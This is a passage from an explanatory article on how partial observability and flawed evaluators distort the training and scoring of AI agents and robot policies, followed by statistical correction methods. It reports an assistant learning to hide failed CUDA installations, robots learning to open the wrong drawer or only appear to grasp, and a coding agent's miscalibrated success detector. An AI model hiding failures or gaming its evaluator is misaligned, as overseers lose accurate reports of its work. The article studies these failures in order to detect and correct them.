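The assistant earns 1 point for installing the drivers and 10 for a working CUDA installation. It loses 5 points for a failed one, and 1 more if it hides the failure. Suppose the log shows that the drivers are installed but has no entry for CUDA. The assistant may have stopped after installing the drivers, or it may have hidden a failed CUDA installation, and the evaluator gives each a probability of 0.5. The apparent return is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

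| What happened after the drivers | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error in the log | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | −2 |
| No attempt | 1 | −2 |

If the CUDA installation works half the time, the policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Average true return | Average apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
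| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Logging errors is actually the best policy, but standard training selects the policy that hides them. The evaluator overestimates each hidden failure by 3 points, and half the trials end in one, so the average overestimation is 1.5 points, an example of deceptive inflation. Training would favor logging errors only if the evaluator assigned a probability above 5/6 to a hidden failure.

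A more suspicious evaluator can cause the opposite problem. Suppose CUDA installs only 10% of the time, so the assistant should stop after the drivers, which earns 1 point. If the evaluator assigns a probability of 0.9 to a hidden failure, stopping has an apparent return of −4.4. Attempting the installation and logging errors has an average true and apparent return of −2.5, so training selects it. The assistant loses 3.5 points of true return on average because it attempts an installation that will probably fail to show that it isn't hiding a failure.

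### Why one of the two must occur

Lang and colleagues prove that training can go wrong only in these two ways, under the assumptions above about the evaluator's data and choices. They consider one policy that is best by apparent return but not by true return, and another that is best by true return but not by apparent return. The first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second (Theorem 4.5).

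The proof starts from the fact that overestimation minus underestimation equals apparent return minus true return, both for any single trial and for a policy's averages. Moving from the truly best policy to the apparently best one raises the apparent return and lowers the true return, so the difference between them grows. The apparently best policy must therefore have more overestimation, which meets the definition of deceptive inflation, or less underestimation, which meets the definition of overjustification.

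In the first CUDA example, the apparent return rises by 1 point and the true return falls by 0.5, which adds up to the 1.5 points of overestimation.

The theorem classifies failures but doesn't predict how often they occur or how severe they are, since both depend on the task and what the evaluator can see.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) trains manipulation policies directly on a vision-language model's preferences, partly because errors in a reward model can spread to the policy. Lang and colleagues show that such methods still maximize the apparent return, because the preferences come from a partial view.

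### Teaching the software what the evaluator can't see

If the training software is given the evaluator's beliefs, it can search for true returns that would explain the evaluator's choices, instead of treating the apparent returns as true. Lang and colleagues tested this on both CUDA cases and on two cases in which an assistant installs Python and can then install NumPy, a mathematics library. By default, a successful NumPy installation produces no message. A "verbose" option reports success, but in a long log that the evaluator doesn't want to read.

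| Task and evaluator's belief | Standard training | Training that models the evaluator's view | Truly best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA works 50% of the time; probability of a hidden failure 0.5 | Hides errors | Hides errors | Logs errors |
| CUDA works 10% of the time; probability of a hidden failure 0.9 | Attempts CUDA, logs errors | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy works 50% of the time; probability of a silent success 0.9 | Stops | Installs with default log | Installs with default log |
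| NumPy works 50% of the time; probability of a silent success 0.1 | Installs with verbose log | Installs with default log | Installs with default log |

Standard training gave the wrong result in all four cases, and modelling the evaluator's view corrected three of them. The fourth still fails because the feedback is ambiguous. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the evaluator's choices show only the average value of the two kinds of success.

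Suppose the evaluator thinks a success is equally likely to have had its errors suppressed or not. The true return is 11 in both cases, but returns of 21 with suppression and 1 without would give the same average and the same choices. Under this second pair, the policy that hides errors would average 8 points and the one that logs them −1.5. No amount of this feedback can determine which pair of returns is correct.

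The second CUDA case has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its correct result to luck. The NumPy cases are not ambiguous, because the logs that the evaluator can interpret with certainty determine enough of the rewards to work out the rest.

These tests used a simulated evaluator whose exact belief was available to the software. Lang and colleagues prove that, if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the inferred returns. But real people's beliefs differ, and someone watching a robot doesn't form a belief about every detail of its surroundings.

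### An evaluator who knows the policy

An evaluator who knew exactly how the policy behaves would score it correctly on average. If the assistant always tries to install CUDA and hides errors, a log without a CUDA message can only mean a hidden failure. An evaluator who knows this scores that log −5 instead of −2. The policy's apparent return then falls from 4.5 to its true value of 3, which is lower than the return for logging errors.

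The evaluator can still misjudge individual trials. Suppose the assistant stops after installing the drivers in half the trials and tries to install CUDA with errors hidden in the other half. In 100 trials, 50 end without an attempt (1 point each), 25 end in a hidden failure (−5 each) and 25 succeed. The 75 trials without a success all produce the same log, so the evaluator gives each of them the group's average score, −1. This overestimates the 25 failures by 4 points each and underestimates the 50 trials without an attempt by 2 points each, so the errors cancel.

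The proof relies on the same cancellation. Lang and colleagues call such an evaluator unrealistic, since it would need to know the precise policy and how the environment works, and reason perfectly about both. It would also have to keep updating its belief as training changes the policy.

### Does this apply to robots?

The theory assumes that the policy sees the complete true state, which a real robot can't do. A robot that doesn't know whether its fingers closed on a cube can't hide only its failed grasps. But it can still hide failures without knowing which attempts failed. In the CUDA example, the assistant chooses to suppress errors before it finds out whether the installation will fail. The robot hand likewise didn't need to detect that it had missed. It only had to repeat a movement that had scored well.

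The central step of the proof compares the average true and apparent returns of two policies, so it also applies regardless of what the policies see, including when they act on incomplete sensor data. It still applies when a vision model replaces the person, provided that the model's scores and the true returns are on the same scale.

The word "deceptive" can be misleading here. The definition requires only that overestimation and apparent return both increase, so a robot can meet it without intending to deceive or having any concept of an observer. For example, the robot hand would meet it even if its software did not represent the person watching.

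Vision models used as rewards score some successes too low and some failures too high. In one example from *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, gave a robot 2 out of 5 after it had opened a drawer as instructed. In another recording, the model gave 5 out of 5 although the robot was still holding a toy monkey above a towel. According to the paper, rewarding failures can reinforce the wrong behaviour, while scoring successes too low weakens the signal the robot learns from.

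*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained only on yes-or-no rewards from a vision-language model that was given a generic instruction. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. In an example from a nut-assembly task, the model classified the attempt as successful before the robot had finished. The paper's remedy is to use demonstrations of the task to improve the model's instructions.

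A robot trained inside a world model may also learn to exploit the model's errors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that does better in the real environment. The paper proves that such misrankings are essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large, and obtains the matching result for flawed rewards as a special case. However, training won't necessarily select the worse policy from a misranked pair.

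### The wrong drawer

In *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the robot improved at its task while also learning to open the wrong drawer, a problem that is harder to notice than a policy that never succeeds. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open, and the researchers recorded a wrong-object failure if the arm failed the task but opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further.

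The researchers trained copies of one policy with different rewards. Some copies received rewards from Robometer, a vision-language reward model that scored eight frames from a camera the policy didn't use. For comparison, other copies received the simulator's own measure of task completion. Each training run used 5,040 trials, and the researchers then tested every policy on the same 512 starting conditions. They also tested policies from three runs per reward on a physical arm, without further training.

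| Reward used in training | Simulation: task completed | Simulation: wrong drawer | Physical arm: task completed | Physical arm: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's measure | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training on either Robometer or the simulator's own measure improved the robot's success rate, but only Robometer made the robot open the wrong drawer more often. This effect is well supported in simulation, where wrong-drawer failures increased in all five Robometer runs and three further runs confirmed the result. Training on another reward model, RoboReward-8B, produced a similar increase of 11.6 points. On the physical robot, the difference between Robometer and the simulator's measure was 14.2 points, but this estimate is less precise, with a 95% interval from about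 4 to 25 points.

A conventional test would not have revealed the problem. On the initial policy's trials, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 for separating successes from all failures, but only 0.539, close to guessing, for separating successes from wrong-drawer failures. The overall figure was high because 352 of the 424 failures were of other, easily recognised kinds, mostly trials in which the robot had made little progress.

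Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, had tried to teach the model to follow instructions by pairing recordings with instructions from other tasks and training it to give those pairs no credit. That apparently didn't teach it to distinguish two drawers in one cabinet. Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples of a robot performing the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

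### Predicting which failures will grow

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. Suppose training maximizes the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The best policy then satisfies

new share of an outcome ∝ old share × average of e^(reward/β) over its trials.

A smaller β means stronger training. The factor of 10 in the robot-hand table corresponds to a reward of 1 and a β of 0.43. Under weak training, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward exceeds the average for all trials.

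On the initial policy's trials, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average over all trials was 0.32. Because both scores are above the overall average, training should make both outcomes more common. In five runs that started from a different policy, 302 trials that had ended in other failures became successes after training, and 189 became wrong-drawer failures.

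With stronger training, the highest-scoring trials matter most, so the success rate eventually falls if those trials are failures. This happened in two runs with a more restricted training method, in which the robot could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of random inputs.

A second task provided a better test because Luo and colleagues made their predictions before training. The robot had to stack a red cube on a block while ignoring a decoy cube. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so decoy stacks mainly replaced target stacks. Robometer scored stacks made from the second position higher, so the researchers predicted that decoy stacks would increase only when a similarly coloured decoy was in that position. Decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

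The researchers recommend checking a reward model before training. The check involves running the initial policy, labeling the outcomes and comparing the average score of each harmful outcome with that of the trials it could replace. This took between 120 and 512 trials in their nine studies and gave the right answer in all of them, although two of the predictions were made after training. The check can only test for failures that someone has thought to label, and the initial policy has to produce enough of them to measure.

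Luo and colleagues also corrected the reward in simulation. After each trial, the software puts every object not named in the instruction back in its original position, renders the images again and scores them with Robometer. Opening the upper drawer then earns no reward, because the drawer appears unmoved. With this reward, the simulated robot completed the drawer task in 31.3% of trials and opened the wrong drawer in 16.0%, almost the same as with the simulator's own measure. On the physical arm, the figures were 18.3% and 10.8%. In the stacking arrangement where the rate of decoy stacks had reached 69%, decoy stacks disappeared and the success rate rose from 19% to 82%.

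Simpler fixes worked less well. Training more gently only slowed the growth of wrong-drawer failures. Withholding the reward whenever another object moved did not work on the drawer task, because successful trials often nudged the other drawers too.

The re-rendering method needs privileged state, so it can't directly score trials on a physical robot. It also wouldn't have stopped the robot hand from only appearing to grasp the object. The method removes credit only for moving the wrong object, and the hand was in front of the right one.

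## How can a distorted score be detected and corrected?

In the drawer experiments, a few hundred labelled trials showed which failures Robometer would reward. Researchers can check any evaluator in a similar way, by finding out what actually happened in a sample of trials and comparing it with the recorded verdicts.

### Comparing the verdicts

Detecting a distorted score starts with logging the robot's estimate, its self-report and the evaluator's estimate for every trial, all timestamped by one clock. For example, a robot might report success when it lets go of a bottle, and the evaluator's camera might take its picture two seconds later. If the bottle rolled off the table in between, the robot and the evaluator would disagree even though both read the scene correctly. Someone reading the log could explain the disagreement only by comparing the timestamps.

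The log should record the robot's and the evaluator's state estimates as well as their verdicts. When the verdicts disagree, a researcher can then apply the evaluator's rule to the robot's estimate. If the result matches the robot's verdict, the disagreement comes from their different estimates, and if it matches the evaluator's, it comes from their different rules.

The next step is to count how often each pair of verdicts occurs and to check some trials of each kind. Suppose a warehouse runs 400 trials and checks 160 of them with a tape measure:

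| Self-report | Evaluator's verdict | Trials | Checked | True successes found | Estimated true successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | 240 | 30 | 27 | 216 |
| Success | Failure | 80 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Failure | Success | 20 | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Failure | Failure | 60 | 30 | 1 | 2 |

The evaluator's score is 65%, the robot's own score is 80%, and the estimated true rate is 70% (280 out of 400). If the warehouse had checked only the 100 disagreements and trusted every agreement, it would have counted 302 successes, or 75.5%. Most of the difference comes from about 24 trials in which the robot and the evaluator made the same mistake, which checking only disagreements would miss.

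The estimate of 24 is rough, because three errors in 30 checked trials are compatible with an error rate from 2% to 27%, or 5 to 64 of the 240 trials. Even if the check had found no errors, up to about 10% of the agreed successes could still be false.

Checking a score requires evidence that doesn't share the errors of the robot or the evaluator. Rewatching the evaluator's video may only repeat the evaluator's mistake. A tape measure works only until the robot drives off, so warehouse staff have to randomly choose which trials to check while the robot is still parked. It also helps if the person measuring doesn't know the robot's or the evaluator's verdict.

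### Marking close calls as undecided

A *guard band* is a range around the limit in which the evaluator records "undecided" instead of guessing. If the limit is 20 cm and the tracker is accurate to within 1 cm, a reading of 20.3 cm falls inside the guard band.

The width of the band depends on every source of error in measuring the distance. If the tracker's error has a standard deviation of 0.8 cm and the surveyed position of the mark has an independent error of 0.6 cm, the combined error is √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1 cm. This sum excludes the robot's own position error, which the trial is meant to test. With a band of two standard deviations on either side, a robot that truly stopped at 20 cm will get a definite verdict only about once in 20 trials.

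The table applies such bands to the earlier robot, whose error of 10 cm on each axis gave it a true success rate of 86.5%.

| Evaluator's error on each axis | Undecided range | Clear successes | Clear failures | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 19.6–20.4 cm | 85.3% | 12.5% | 2.2% |
| 1 cm | 18–22 cm | 79.9% | 9.1% | 11.0% |
| 3 cm | 14–26 cm | 59.3% | 4.5% | 36.2% |
| 5 cm | 10–30 cm | 33.0% | 2.7% | 64.3% |

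With the 1 cm tracker, the true rate lies between 79.9% (if every undecided trial failed) and 90.9% (if every one succeeded), ignoring the few clear verdicts that are wrong. Measuring the undecided trials by hand would narrow that range, but it would take 110 measurements per 1,000 trials. With the 5 cm tracker, almost two thirds of the trials would need a second measurement, so a better tracker is probably cheaper.

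Dropping the undecided trials and computing the rate from the rest makes the score less accurate. With the 3 cm tracker, the remaining trials give 59.3 / (59.3 + 4.5) = 92.9%, while ignoring the measurement error gives 84.0%, which is closer to the true rate. Failures tend to lie just outside the limit, so dropping undecided trials removes a larger share of the failures than of the successes.

The same kind of range works when the doubt comes from something other than measurement. In their audit of physics-engine errors, Zhou and colleagues computed the success rate twice, counting every affected trial first as a failure and then as a success. On five tasks, the range was 75.8% to 98.5% for the policy LingBot-VA and 86.0% to 96.0% for HyVLA. The first range contains the second, so the ranges alone can't show which policy is better. The researchers report the range and the number of affected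 trials, and get their best single estimate by replaying the recorded actions with the error removed. The range is reliable only if their detector missed no artifact that would change a verdict.

Someone also has to choose the limits in a simulated benchmark. A reader can use the margins that *SPECOLA* records to work out how a different limit would change the score. In its example, the two policies passed 46 and 26 of 50 trials, and the margins show how many of those verdicts would change if the limit moved by a few millimetres.

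### Correcting with known error rates

A guard band needs a measured distance, which a judge that answers only yes or no doesn't provide. For such a judge, the earlier formula for the measured rate m can be run backwards. It was

m = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p,

where p is the true success rate. Subtracting FPR from both sides and dividing by TPR − FPR gives

p = (m − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.36, a measured rate of 63% gives (0.63 − 0.36) / (0.90 − 0.36) = 0.27 / 0.54 = 50%, the true rate.

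*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula and requires the TPR to be higher than the FPR. When the two are close, the formula divides by a number near zero, and Fiedler warns that the result becomes unstable. The formula can also give an impossible result. For the judge above, a measured rate of 30% would imply a true rate of −11%, which is a sign that the assumed error rates don't fit these trials.

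The error rates are themselves estimates, and their uncertainty can outweigh the benefit. Suppose someone measures them on 50 true successes and 50 true failures, and the judge then scores 1,000 other trials. To a good approximation,

variance of p = [variance of m + p² × variance of TPR + (1 − p)² × variance of FPR] / (TPR − FPR)².

At a true rate of 50%, this variance is (0.00023 + 0.00045 + 0.00115) / 0.54² = 0.0063, which gives a standard error of 7.9 points. If the 100 checked trials were a random sample of the same policy's trials, counting the successes among them would give a standard error of √(0.25 / 100) = 5.0 points, so using the judge's 1,000 verdicts would make the estimate less precise.

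Lee and colleagues propose dividing the checks between successes and failures to shorten the confidence interval. In this example, even the best split (about 38 successes and 62 failures) only lowers the standard error to 7.8 points. The correction is worthwhile when the judge is much more accurate, when the set of checked trials is much larger, or when the same set is used for many policies.

### When the error rates come from somewhere else

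Reusing one set of error rates is cheap, and it is also how the correction most often goes wrong. For the earlier policies A and B, with true rates of 60% and 50% but scores of 62% and 70%, a researcher who applied A's error rates (a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.20) to both would get

- (0.62 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 60% for A, which is right
- (0.70 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 71% for B, which is 21 points too high.

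B's false lead grows from 8 points to 11, and it now looks more trustworthy because somebody has "corrected" it.

Correcting a judge's scores with error rates measured on another task can be just as bad. In tests by Navasardyan and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash had a balanced accuracy of 0.90 on one source of deliberate mistakes and 0.60 on assembly, so TPR − FPR was about 0.80 on the first and 0.20 on the second. If two assembly policies truly differ by 20 points, the judge's scores differ by 4. Dividing that by 0.80, the value from the other task, gives a corrected difference of 5 points instead of 20.

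*When the World Is the Test Suite* describes an extreme case from SEAR, a benchmark in which AI coding agents practise on simulated robot tasks. One agent had to write its own success detector and calibrated it on 16 trials. The detector later declared success in 699 trials and was wrong in 91% of them. Sixteen trials would be too few to calibrate a detector even if its error rates never changed.

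A more careful check can have the same weakness. *OSCAR* (2026), which introduces a world model for robots, used GPT-5 to judge generated videos. It tested the judge on 100 real recordings with human labels and found a true positive rate of 0.66 and a false positive rate of 0.10. The paper concludes that the judge under-reports success, but at these rates that holds only for policies that succeed in more than about 23% of trials. A policy that succeeds in 10% would score about 16%. The rates also come from real recordings, and the judge may make other kinds of errors on generated videos.

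### Auditing a sample of the same trials

*Prediction-powered inference* doesn't need error rates from elsewhere. It combines a cheap judge's verdicts on many trials with an audit, in which somebody establishes the true outcome of a small random sample from the same policy and tasks. With success counted as 1 and failure as 0, the estimate is

judge's average on the many trials + average of (truth − judge's verdict) on the audited trials.

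*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) calls the second term the *rectifier*. It uses the audit to measure the judge's bias on these trials, whatever that bias is. For the judge above, the first term averages 63% and the rectifier averages 50% − 63% = −13%, which gives the correct rate of 50%. For policy B, the judge's average of 70% and a rectifier of −20% also give the correct rate of 50%.

How much the judge helps depends on how much the difference (truth − verdict) varies from trial to trial. The table shows this effect for a true success rate of 50%, with 1,000 judged trials and 100 separately audited trials.

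| | TPR 0.90, FPR 0.36 | TPR 0.97, FPR 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trials with difference +1 (success rejected) | 5% | 1.5% |
| Share of trials with difference −1 (failure passed) | 18% | 2.5% |
| Variance of the difference | 0.23 − 0.13² = 0.213 | 0.04 − 0.01² = 0.040 |
| Divided by 100 audited trials | 0.00213 | 0.00040 |
| Variance of the judge's verdicts | 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.233 | 0.51 × 0.49 = 0.250 |
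| Divided by 1,000 judged trials | 0.00023 | 0.00025 |
| Sum of the two divided variances | 0.00236 | 0.00065 |
| Standard error | 4.9 points | 2.5 points |

The audit alone has a standard error of 5.0 points. Adding 1,000 verdicts from the first judge reduces that error about as much as auditing six more trials would, while adding 1,000 from the second judge reduces it about as much as auditing 285 more.

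A poor judge's verdicts should get less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version of the method that multiplies every verdict by a number λ, both in the judge's average and in the rectifier. Setting λ to 0 uses only the audit, and setting it to 1 gives the method above. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and a suitable λ keeps its variance no higher than that of the audit alone. For the first judge, the best λ is about 0.53, which lowers the standard error to 4.2 points and makes the 1,000 verdicts as informative as 40 audited trials instead of six.

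The method requires a separate audit for each new policy because it doesn't reuse error rates from other policies. The audited trials must also be a random sample. If the auditors mostly check disagreements, they have to weight each trial by the inverse of its probability of being selected. In the table of 400 warehouse trials, this weighting scaled 27 successes up to 216.

### Using a simulator as the judge

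Real trials can be used to correct scores from simulated ones. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) ran a robot arm on real objects and repeated each trial in simulation with a 3D model of the same object in the same place. They then used the average difference between the real and simulated scores to correct the results of many further simulations.

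The researchers used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and built each 3D model from a single photograph. The additional simulations used up to 2,100 other objects. Because a tiny change in an object's position can change the outcome of a trial, they simulated each real starting position 20 times, varying it within a 2 cm square, and averaged the results. Scores ranged from 0 for no grasp to 1 for a completed task.

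The experiments tested two policies. One had learned to put a tomato on a plate and now had to handle other objects. The other was π0, a general-purpose policy fine-tuned on seven objects. With 60 paired trials at a time, the experiments measured how many real trials the simulations could replace without widening the confidence interval.

| Test | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of real − simulated | Real trials saved |
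|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

Simulation can help only if the variance in the fourth column is smaller than the variance in the third. It wasn't smaller in the last test, where the real robot's average score was 0.98 and there was almost no variation for a simulator to predict. In the first test the variance fell by nearly half, which would ideally reduce the number of trials needed by nearly half. The actual reduction was smaller, probably because the confidence intervals must account for the wider range that corrected scores can take.

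The savings don't include the work of building the simulation. They also depend on the paired and additional objects coming from the same population, but the real objects were toys on hand and the additional ones came from an online collection. In the second test, π0's simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the additional ones. If the additional objects are harder, the corrected estimate is nearly 5 points too low for the real ones. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists yet.

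*Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) applied the method to grasping letter-shaped blocks. Each policy was tested in three sets of 20 paired trials, 1,000 further simulations, and 300 real trials that served as a reference. For the policy π0.5, the reference result was 65%. The real trials in the three sets gave 75%, 55% and 75% on their own, and the corrected estimates were 70%, 66% and 71%.

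The paired trials don't support this apparent large gain in stability. The real and simulated outcomes differed in 19 of the 60 pairs, so the difference has a variance of 0.31, compared with 0.22 for the real outcomes. By the rule above, adding the simulations should have made the estimates less stable. Three sets are too few to measure a spread reliably, so the narrow range may well be due to chance.

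Pairing isn't always possible, for instance when the available data come from an older policy or another robot. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on such data to predict how the current policy will do in a given situation, then corrects the network's predictions with real trials held out of the training. In tests on driving and robot manipulation, this reduced the variance of the estimate by up to 38.4%, equivalent to needing 38% fewer real trials for the same precision.

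All these methods treat the real trial's recorded score as correct. If the person scoring the real robot marks a failed grasp as a success, the correction moves the simulator's average towards that incorrect score.

### What a published result should state

Badithela and colleagues note that most studies report success rates from 20 to 40 trials. With 30 trials and a perfect evaluator, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ±18 points. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends about 100 real trials for a single rate, which reduces the margin to ±10 points. It also reports that one industrial team, TRI LBM, runs 50 real trials per task, policy and condition, in random order and without telling the evaluator which policy is running.

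The number of trials says nothing about the evaluator's errors, so a reader also needs to know:

- the success condition, including any limit, and the moment at which the evaluator applied it
- who or what gave the verdicts, from which cameras or sensors, and for an AI model the version and exact prompt
- what the evaluator shares with the robot, such as a map, a camera, a calibration or an underlying model
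- the evaluator's measurement error, or its TPR and FPR with the number of trials behind each, and whether those trials came from the same policies and tasks
- how many trials were undecided or dropped, and how the score treats them
- the raw rate next to any corrected rate, with an interval that includes the uncertainty of the correction.

A model's score for a robot recording can depend on how the instruction is worded. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports a test in which GPT-5.1 scored recordings against reworded versions of the same instruction. The model rated the same recording a failure under one version and a success under another in 15.3% of cases when only individual words changed, and in 30.0% when the rewording switched between describing the action and describing the goal.

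Publishing the individual verdicts lets others recompute the score with a different limit or correction. Chen released all 20,628 predictions used to compare RoboJev with other judges.

A ceiling tracker measured the warehouse robot's position two seconds after the robot reported arrival. The tracker doesn't use the robot's map and has an error of 1 cm on each axis. To succeed, the robot had to be within 20 cm of the mark. Of 1,000 trials, 799 ended less than 18 cm away, 91 ended more than 22 cm away, and 110 fell in between. Tape measurements showed that 66 of those 110 were within the limit, for a success rate of 86.5%. They also matched the tracker's classification in all 50 trials drawn at random from the other 890. With only 50 checked, up to about 6% of the classifications of those 890 trials could still be wrong.
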